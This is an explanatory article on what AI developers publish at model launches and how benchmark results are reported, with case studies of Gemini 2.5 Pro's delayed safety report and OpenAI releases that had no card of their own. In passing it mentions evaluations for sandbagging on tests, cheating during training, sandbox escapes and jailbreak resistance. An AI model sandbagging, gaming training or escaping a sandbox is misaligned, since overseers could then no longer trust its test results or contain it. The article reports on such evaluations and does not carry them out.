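# Missing model cards and technical reports at AI model launches: what evidence developers publish, and the norms for disclosing benchmark results

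## What developers publish with a new model

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes an announcement with benchmark scores on the same day. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which companies use to compare a new model with their earlier ones and with rivals' models. Many companies also publish a longer document on how they built and tested the model and which risks they found. In the first days after release, these documents are often the main evidence outsiders have, because most of the leading commercial models run only on their developers' servers and the developers do much of the testing before release.

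Norms and laws on what model cards and technical reports should contain, and when they are due, are still developing. Developers publish some of these documents weeks after the model and never publish others. Some documents describe a different version of the model. Documentation lag is the number of days between first public access to a model and the publication of its first card or report. In 2023 and 2024, leading developers pledged to governments that they would report publicly on their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). Researchers have since begun to score companies on how much they disclose.

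### Four kinds of document

The developer writes all four of the documents that can accompany a launch. Nearly every launch has an announcement, a web page that mixes results with marketing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, has customer testimonials, prices, forty rows of scores and footnotes on how OpenAI obtained them. Readers can check claims of rank against such a table. For instance, OpenAI opens the page by calling Astra the world's most intelligent model, but its own table shows Astra scoring 61.2 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

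A model card is a document, usually short, in which a developer states a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Readers can use it to judge whether the developer tested the model for a given use. Some cards give very little detail. Google DeepMind's August 2026 card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, only refers readers to the previous model's card for training-data processing, hardware and software.

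A system card is longer than a model card and describes the deployed model, its safety tests and safeguards, and the developer's reasons for releasing it. It usually includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Many large developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Readers can use the system card to check whether the developer followed that policy.

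A technical report is a paper in which a developer describes how it built a model and how well the model performs. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens such reports to academic papers. One report may cover a whole family of models, as Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) does for 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and two older models. If the report is detailed enough, specialists can check whether the method could plausibly produce the results, and sometimes reproduce the method.

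Companies use these names loosely, so a document's contents are a better guide than its title. For example, xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) "this model card" in the introduction.

### Where the cards came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card in response to systems such as commercial face recognition, whose errors on darker-skinned women became known only after companies had put the systems into use. The paper proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that could change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

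The proposal mainly called for developers to break down results by group, with error bars. Its sample card for a program that detects smiles shows a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, meaning that the program was wrong more often when it classified them as smiling. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this. Another sample card, for a program that rates comments for toxicity, compares versions 1 and 5. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. The researchers concluded that each new release needs an updated card.

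"Model Cards for Model Reporting" allows a company to give only basic facts about proprietary training data and does not require it to reveal its training techniques. The paper says that a card is only as accurate as its creator is honest, and it recommends other checks alongside the card, such as third-party audits.

Like many frontier releases since, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains plenty of test scores and a long safety section but little about how the model was built. OpenAI attached a system card that covers risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and describes the experts who tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how it built the dataset.

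OpenAI was fairly open about the scores themselves. It reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile, and 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. It also stated how many worked examples each benchmark prompt contained. OpenAI checked for contamination, meaning test questions that appear in the training data. For the exams, it ran a second version without the questions GPT-4 had seen and reported the lower of the two scores. It dropped the BIG-bench benchmark after finding parts of it in the training set. It also disclosed that it had trained GPT-4 on part of the practice material for GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the model scored 92%. Outsiders could hardly have established any of this themselves, because they had no training data to search.

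### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. The tester chooses a version of the model and a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits used to run the benchmark. The tester also decides how many attempts the model gets, how much computation it can use, and whether an answer key, a program or another language model grades the answers. Each choice can change the score, sometimes by more than the gap between rival models.

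The model version is the easiest detail to state. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a 2025 model card, gives the exact identifiers of the versions tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, is harder to read because Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, with strong safeguards, and as Mythos, with looser ones, for approved organisations. The 76.3% listed for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, is Mythos's score. According to a note under the table, each lab's scores on that benchmark come from different tasks, so the row can't be used to rank the labs.

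The harness can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules a model must work out by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the standard harness, used for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the alternative. Its best result in the alternative was 99.9%, at a lower effort setting.

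ARC Prize regards both numbers as legitimate, one for comparing models on equal terms and the other for seeing what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A table that mixes them is misleading. In its announcement, OpenAI printed 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness. Sol's 7.8% came from the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because weeks earlier it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about Sol itself. Some of the apparent jump therefore comes from the change of harness. Astra's 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with 7.8%, and that is still a very large gain.

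Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer, for example by reasoning longer or sampling many answers. In the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. OpenAI's launch table lists the highest score at any effort level, which slightly overstates a model's performance because the best of several noisy results is partly luck.

The number of attempts needs more care, because three different procedures can all produce a percentage score. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently on each try. On a single attempt, often written pass@1, it scores 60% on average. If the harness collects five answers and submits the most common one (majority voting), the score rises to 68%. If the grader counts the question as solved when any of the five answers is right, it rises to 99%. A user can copy majority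 voting at five times the cost, but the any-of-five method is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer, for example by running the code. Google states in its 2025 card that its scores are pass@1, without majority voting unless it indicates otherwise.

OpenAI reported both single-attempt and four-attempt scores on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. The much lower result means that Sol tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly, which readers could not tell from the single-attempt score alone.

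Errors in graders and settings also affect published results. Nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Readers know this because the card has a change log.

### How much a small lead shows

Even with every condition fixed, a score contains some luck, because a benchmark is only a sample of the tasks its makers could have set. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

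√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error is roughly how far a model's score typically lies from what it would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% range extends about twice that in each direction, from 76.4% to 83.6%.

The gap between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score alone because it includes the error in both. If one model scores 80% and another 78%, the standard error of the gap is about 2.6 points. Two equally good models would differ by two points or more in over 40% of such comparisons, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Comparing the models task by task would often reduce the uncertainty, but that requires per-task results, and launch tables contain only totals.

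On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, OpenAI's table lists Astra at 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 73.7%. By the same formula, the benchmark would need nearly 100,000 tasks for Astra's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 5 to be twice its standard error. Mitchell and colleagues asked for error bars in 2018. The benchmark tables on the Astra and Fable 5.2 pages have no error bars, though Astra's system card gives 95% confidence intervals for some safety tests.

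The two companies also report different scores for the same model. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, a test of scientific work done by computer, OpenAI lists its own model Astra at 64.6%, while Anthropic's table, published two months later, lists it at 68.1%. The difference could be due to chance, a different harness or different settings. Neither table has enough detail to determine the cause, and Anthropic directs readers to its system card for the methods.

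### What a card contains in late 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, covered the new one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The following outline uses the card's section numbers but is incomplete because it is based on his review, which concentrates on what is new.

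| Section | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Summary of the model's training |
| 2 | Tests under Anthropic's safety framework: biological threats, autonomy, a report on capabilities by the outside evaluator METR, an update on alignment risk |
| 3 | Cybersecurity |
| 4 | Safeguards and harmlessness |
| 5 | Safety when the model acts as an agent, including influence campaigns and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) |
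| 6 | Alignment: cheating during training, impossible tasks, behaviour in pilot use, sandbox escapes, honesty, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, study of the model's internals |
| Not numbered in the review | Model welfare |

The biology section illustrates the level of detail. Anthropic had teams of specialists work on difficult problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic concluded from this and other evidence that the model had not crossed the company's next biology threshold. Because Anthropic published its evidence along with its conclusions, Mowshowitz could assess them. He agrees about biology, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have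 crossed the threshold. He rejects the company's similar conclusion about autonomy.

What model cards disclose about how models are built has changed little since GPT-4. Mowshowitz found nothing meaningfully new in the Fable 5.2 training summary. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed for the first Fable 5 release, earlier in 2026, despite a lengthy system card. The section on data and training in OpenAI's Astra card has three paragraphs, which describe diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning mostly in general terms.

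Publication dates can be hard to recover. OpenAI's change log preserves the launch date and each later revision, but the index at Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has one column for the date on which Google "published or updated" a card. A revision can therefore replace the original publication date, which readers need to work out how long after launch the card appeared.

### When only the announcement exists

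Outsiders can recover part of the missing evidence. Once a model is on sale, anyone with the budget can rerun a public benchmark in a harness they choose, and organisations such as ARC Prize do so quickly. If the announcement has detailed footnotes, outsiders can see why their result differs from the developer's.

Other evidence is available only from the company. Contamination checks require the training data. Many dangerous-capability evaluations require the model without its safeguards, which ordinary customers never get. OpenAI, for example, removed Astra's safeguards when it tested whether the model could turn software flaws into working attacks. A reader with only the announcement may not know whether anyone outside the company examined the model before release, what they found, or why the company judged the remaining risk acceptable. When the model card is missing, outsiders cannot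 tell whether the company skipped the tests or ran them all and kept the results private.

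## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a safety report published after launch

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, as an "experimental" model, without a model card, system card or technical report. The company presented it as its most capable model yet and claimed that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", as quoted two weeks later in Fortune's *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). During launch week, the newsletter Transformer pointed out that the announcement did not contain the word "safety".

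Google had signed public promises to report on models like Gemini 2.5 Pro. The dispute that followed was over what those promises required and whether Google had broken them.

### Three documents in three months

On April 2, eight days after the launch, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later, Google had published neither. It published a six-page model card on April 16 and had expanded it to 17 pages by May 9.

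Google published the longer technical report last because it had tied the report to the general availability of the 2.5 models. Wikipedia's *Gemini (language model)* dates the stable release of Gemini 2.5 to June 17. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, dates the report to late June.

| Document | Date (2025) | Time since first public access | Relative to general availability |
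| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-page model card | April 16 | 22 days | 62 days before |
| Expanded 17-page card | May 9 | 45 days | 39 days before |
| Technical report | Late June | About 90 days | Up to two weeks after |

The documentation lag was therefore 22 days. The lag for the dangerous-capability results is harder to determine. The May 9 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) corrects a chart and a table of those results from an earlier version. Google probably first published the results between April 16 and May 9, but the card has no change log showing the exact date.

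### What Google had promised

In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". A model was in scope if it was "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". It should also cover limitations that affect which uses are appropriate, the model's effects on social problems such as bias and unfairness, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

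None of this text sets a deadline, so read literally, it allows a report on launch day or a year later. The rest of the pledge suggests an earlier date, because it ties the report to a public release and describes the adversarial testing as "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". A company needs that evidence before it deploys, so it should have most of the report's contents by release day. But this argument relies on the pledge's purpose, and Google could fairly reply that a report published three weeks after launch still meets the pledge.

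The passages that Fortune and Transformer quoted don't define "significant", so its meaning depends on the scope clause. On launch day, Google claimed to lead by "meaningful margins", so it could hardly deny that its model was ahead of the frontier. Three weeks later, this was less obvious. OpenAI released o3 on April 16, the day Google published its first card, and Google's May table shows o3 ahead of the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (20.3% to 18.8%), and on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest (88.9% to 86.7%). The clause only makes sense if "current" refers to the day of release. If it meant the day of the report, a company could wait until a rival overtook it and then have no obligation to publish.

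The clause also gives developers a reason to describe their models modestly. OpenAI declined to write a safety report for GPT-4.1 that same month, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model".

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, much as it had when it accepted a G7 code of conduct in October 2023. It also promised "public transparency" about how it assesses risks. Under the commitments, companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should share those details with their home governments.

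Again, the quoted passages set no date. The Seoul text goes further than the White House text on outside testing, because companies must "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risk. The words "if at all" mean that a company can comply by stating that nobody outside was involved, and fails only if it says nothing about outside involvement. When Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government institutes for AI safety had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google spokesperson's statement did not address the question, although Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

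### Whether a preview is a release

Google called the accusation that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). In mid-April, Google still called the model a "preview". It said that it would release the detailed report with the final version, and that it would publish such reports "once per model family". If the report is due at general availability, the April model card was two months early.

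Google seems to have applied the same rule before. Google DeepMind's index of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which the company released only as an experimental model, according to a footnote.

Google could have published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and revised it when the model changed, as it revised the card in May. There was some reason to wait, since companies use previews to find problems, and a preview can change before the final version, which would leave a long report out of date. The May version did differ from the March one. Its score rose from 70.4% to 75.6% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and fell from 86.7% to 83.0% on AIME 2025. The new version's label dates it to May 6, and Google published the revised card three days later.

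The label also did not change who could use the model. By mid-April Google was making it widely available to American college students. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that nobody would accept a car or a plane whose maker rushed it to market and looked into safety later. Her comparison leaves out Google's claim that it tested the model first, but the critics have the better argument about what "release" means. The parts of the White House text that the press quoted apply to public releases and make no exception for previews, and a preview that ordinary people can use is a public release in any normal sense of the words.

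### What the cards contained

Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager" and saw it as evidence of a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He complained mainly that it left out key results, such as how the model responded to attempts to trick it into giving instructions for biological weapons.

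The safety scores Google did publish were hard to use. According to a footnote in the May card, earlier versions had the same types of evaluation, so the May table is a fair guide to them. It gives results from five automated tests, each only as a difference from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much older model. For example, the March version of 2.5 Pro broke Google's content rules in text 7.0 percentage points less often. Google gives neither model's actual rate, so the drop could be from 8% to 1% or from 40% to 33%. Google also warns that the results can't be compared with those in its earlier cards because it had changed the tests.

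Compared with the White House list, the expanded card has safety evaluations and a short passage on limitations, but no section on fairness or bias. Google describes adversarial testing by specialists and automated systems but publishes no results from it. Google also mentions outside testers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but reports "solely on internal evaluations". The May version therefore still fell short of the pledge on content, which is a firmer criticism than the one about timing.

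Its main addition is about eight pages on dangerous capabilities. Google's safety framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards, and much lower "alert thresholds" as early warnings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level in that area if it would cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of 12 hard challenges designed for experienced security professionals. In response, Google announced more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

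People had been using the model for at least three weeks before they could learn that it had set off an early warning. This is probably the most concrete consequence of the delay, although an alert of this kind does not mean that the model was dangerous.

The May card also contains a discrepancy in the model's results on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Google corrected the average score to 0.73, where 1 stands for a good human solution. A few pages later, it still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. The two figures may measure different things, but Google does not explain how they fit together, and it relies on the model's weak results on this benchmark to rule out two critical levels.

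The card's benchmark table is quite informative about the launch claim. Compared with rival models from before the launch, the March version was far ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 18.8% to 8.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its coding results were mixed. It beat Claude on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code, by 68.6% to 64.9% in the answer format used for both, but it roughly tied with xAI's Grok 3 on LiveCodeBench and trailed Claude on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by 63.8% to 70.3%. The claim's reference to "common benchmarks" was therefore too broad. According to Google's notes, its SWE-bench harness generated several attempts and had the model re-score them, while rivals' scores came from their own reports, which used different harnesses. The true gap on SWE-bench could therefore be larger or smaller than the table shows.

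### Whether the tests came first

Bankston saw two possible explanations for the thin April model card. Google might not have finished its safety testing before release, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until everyone could use the model. Google's promise of a report at general availability fits the second explanation, but the wording of its documents doesn't rule out the first.

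On April 2, Google said it had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. The card lists these separately from the dangerous-capability tests under the safety framework, so the statement would be true even if Google had run those tests later. Google also writes in the card that its Gemini 2.0 results had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would not reach any critical level. As Google then described the framework, it tested models at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability. It set the alert thresholds low enough that, if a model stayed below them, Google could expect its successors to stay below the critical levels until the next round of tests.

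Google may therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro largely on the basis of its predecessor's results. The card does not date the tests, so outsiders cannot tell. If it did, the safety margin was sufficient this time, since the new model crossed an alert threshold but stayed below the critical level. But only Google could have known that at launch, and users had to trust it.

### The lawmakers' letter

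The dispute resurfaced in August 2025, when the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter signed by 60 British lawmakers. The lawmakers accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, that the UK's AI Security Institute and other third parties test its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

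Google's reply came nearly five months after Fortune had asked the question in April. It included no findings from the outside tests and no dates, so it does not show whether the institute had access to the model before the public did. The institute's involvement is plausible, because when Google DeepMind (2025) announced a broader partnership with it that December, the company described their earlier collaboration as one about testing.

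Like the earlier accusations, the letter is weak evidence of a breach because the pledges set no deadline. Its demands are more useful, since they would fill the gaps in the Seoul text. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can access a model, which would end the argument over previews. They also asked Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, name the outside testers for each release, and state exactly when the testing took place.

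### Google's cards from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google has met some of these demands in practice since then, at least for its largest models.

| Model | First public access | First card | Dangerous-capability evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Same day | Separate report, with outside tests of an earlier version |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | Same day | Mostly Gemini 3.1 Pro's results |
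| Gemini 4 Argon | Mid-October 2026 | By October 13, 2026 | Separate report, with outside tests |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10, 2026 (selected users from late October) | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | Not established | Not established |

The model card for Gemini 3 Pro leaked early, on the morning of the launch, and developers were already discussing it on X, according to Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it provides more information than earlier cards on training data, distribution and intended uses.

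Google moved the dangerous-capability results to a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), whose date gives the launch month but no day. This report does include outside testers' findings. Testers of chemical and biological risks concluded that the model could save time for technically trained users but offered little to others, and sometimes set them back. Testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google does not name these testers in that part of the report.

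They also tested "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google argues from its own capability tests that the final version was not materially different. This is a reasonable way to get outside testing done before a launch, but the results apply to the released model only if one accepts Google's comparison.

Google published results for both generations, so readers can compare them. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 on what appears to be the same set. Google had also added a harder set of 13 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Google judged that the model was again above the alert threshold and below the critical level.

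Google also now says that it runs its early-warning evaluations for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, a phrase that would cover a preview. It reassesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is an example of that rule applied to a smaller model. It had a card by the end of launch day, although some posts that week said it had none. A later version of Wikipedia's *Gemini (language model)* gives May 19, 2026 as the release date, and Google's index gives the same date for the card. The index may show only the latest revision, but a card last revised on launch day must have existed by then. The card could have appeared some hours after the model, which may be why the posts said it was missing.

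The posts would have been more accurate if they had complained about the card's contents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the architecture, training data, hardware, software, known limitations, acceptable uses, evaluation approach and safety policies. It refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, for risks and safeguards. The new material is a benchmark table, a set of automated safety scores relative to Gemini 3 Flash, and a summary of tests by specialists.

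Google did not run the full set of dangerous-capability tests on 3.5 Flash. It reasoned that 3.1 Pro had reached no critical level and that 3.5 Flash was not materially more capable in the areas its framework covers. That may well be right, but the model card gives readers little way to check. In the benchmark table of the web version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), 3.5 Flash leads in ten of the 13 rows with scores for both models. On Terminal-bench 2.1, which tests coding agents, it leads by 76.2% to 70.3%. Coding skill is relevant to cyberattacks, and Google ran additional cybersecurity tests, but it reports only that the model stayed below the critical level, without giving scores.

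Bankston worried in 2025 that reporting "once per model family" would leave variants without results of their own. This has partly happened with the Flash models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a card from September 2026, refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for further limitations, and that card refers them to the one for 3.6 Flash.

By contrast, Google has published more detailed safety evidence for its largest models. Its index dates the Gemini 4 Argon card to October 13, 2026, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's safety work on the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, while the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card was six. The report has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and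 another on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them.

Gemini 4 Carbon again raised the question of what counts as a release. Kavukcuoglu announced the model on October 28 in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). According to TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google at first offered it only to a group of cyber defenders, with trusted partners to follow, and took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing. Google published benchmark scores immediately, including 88.2% on the security benchmark SEC-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis had access and produced its own score, but most people could not try the model until November 10, when Kavukcuoglu announced general access in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). A pledge that covers only "public releases" arguably requires nothing during those 13 days, even though the company is already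 advertising the results.

It is unclear whether Carbon had a card on either date. A version of Google's index whose newest entry is from November 5 lists Argon but not Carbon, so Google apparently did not add a Carbon card there during the first eight days of limited access, though it could have published one elsewhere. That version is too old to show whether a card accompanied the general release five days later, or the launch of Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, when Kavukcuoglu published *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

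## GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini Deep Think: releases without a report of their own

Google always said that a full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was coming. For other releases, developers have argued that no separate report was needed. OpenAI said in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. It has also sold a series of "Pro" models, each of which it treats as an existing model given more computation. In February 2026, Google answered questions about an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think by pointing to its tests of an earlier model. All three arguments have some merit, and results that the companies published later help to show how much.

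### GPT-4.1: not at the frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on April 14, 2025. At first it offered them only to developers, through its API (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). The models scored higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks but had no system card. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (summarised in AllSides, 2025).

This is a fair reading of the White House pledge, which committed companies to publish reports only for models more powerful than the current frontier. GPT-4.1 probably wasn't one. Two days after releasing it, OpenAI launched o3, a stronger reasoning model, and published the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) at the same time.

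But less than seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5, even though it reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI could argue that customers needed to see the tests behind that conclusion because GPT-4.5 was its largest model yet. Still, GPT-4.1 was better at coding, a skill that matters for cyberattacks, and customers got no safety test results for it.

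OpenAI gave a longer defence in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, wrote that the model matched GPT-4o on standard safety evaluations, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*. He added that it had no new modalities and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so the safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models", as quoted in Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*. Developers who adopted GPT-4.1 on launch day could not have used the comparison with o3, because neither o3 nor its card was out yet.

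That month OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with safety scores for its models. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* lists some of GPT-4.1's scores there, such as 0.40 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It also notes that the model was worse than o3 and GPT-4o mini at resisting sophisticated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This doesn't contradict Heidecke, who compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o. Mitchell and colleagues wanted known limits of this kind on the card of every released model, but developers had been building products on GPT-4.1 for about a month before they could read about this one.

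A developer can therefore reasonably skip some dangerous-capability tests when its model is behind the frontier, since a stronger model has usually had them already. But being behind the frontier is a poor reason to leave out ordinary safety scores, which OpenAI eventually published.

### The Pro models: more computation for the same model

OpenAI sells slower and much more expensive Pro versions of its reasoning models. When it released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card because the two share an underlying model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on August 7, explains the relationship more fully: GPT-5 Pro is GPT-5 Thinking in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute.

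The system makes several attempts at the same problem at once, instead of thinking for longer along one line, and then selects or combines them. The trained parameters stay the same. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card how many attempts GPT-5 Pro makes or how it arrives at a single answer.

Extra attempts can make a large difference. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts. It will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success in ten is

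1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The formula assumes the attempts are independent. At the opposite extreme, a model with an average of 20% might solve a fifth of the tasks every time and the rest never, so ten attempts would score no higher than one. Real models fall between these extremes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on SRE-Bench.

To turn the 89% into a better product, the system must also recognise the right answer among the ten. If it picks one at random, it is right 20% of the time. If it takes a majority vote on a yes-or-no question, breaking ties at random, it is right only about 2% of the time. Recognising success is easiest where a program can check it. An attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, whereas checking a laboratory protocol may take weeks of experiments.

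OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests for the Pro setting, arguing in the GPT-5 card that the results for GPT-5 Thinking were "strong proxies". This is plausible for tests of behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, because the same parameters produce every attempt. Even for these tests, the results may not match exactly, since a system that drafts several answers has several chances to produce a bad one.

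OpenAI made an exception for biology and ran those tests on GPT-5 Pro as well. It did so because GPT-5 Thinking was close to the company's "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and the parallel compute that Pro uses can raise scores on some evaluations. OpenAI had already decided to apply the safeguards for High capability to both, so the Pro results could not have weakened those safeguards.

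It did not do the same for cybersecurity, but its scoring method there provides some of the same information. On a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI ran GPT-5 Thinking 16 times per challenge and reported pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A system that only picks the best of up to 12 such attempts can't beat that score on average, but one that makes more attempts or lets them build on each other could.

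The card also shows how much the number of tries matters. ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, had failed all 16 tries for its own system card at an exercise that required gaining higher access rights on a small simulated network. When OpenAI gave it 30 tries, it succeeded once. If its true success rate was one in 30, it would fail all 16 tries 58% of the time.

### GPT-5.4 Pro and an accidental test

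OpenAI published less about the next Pro models. It released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025, but its main safety table for that generation covers the Instant and Thinking versions. On March 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together, but its card for the launch, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), is only for Thinking.

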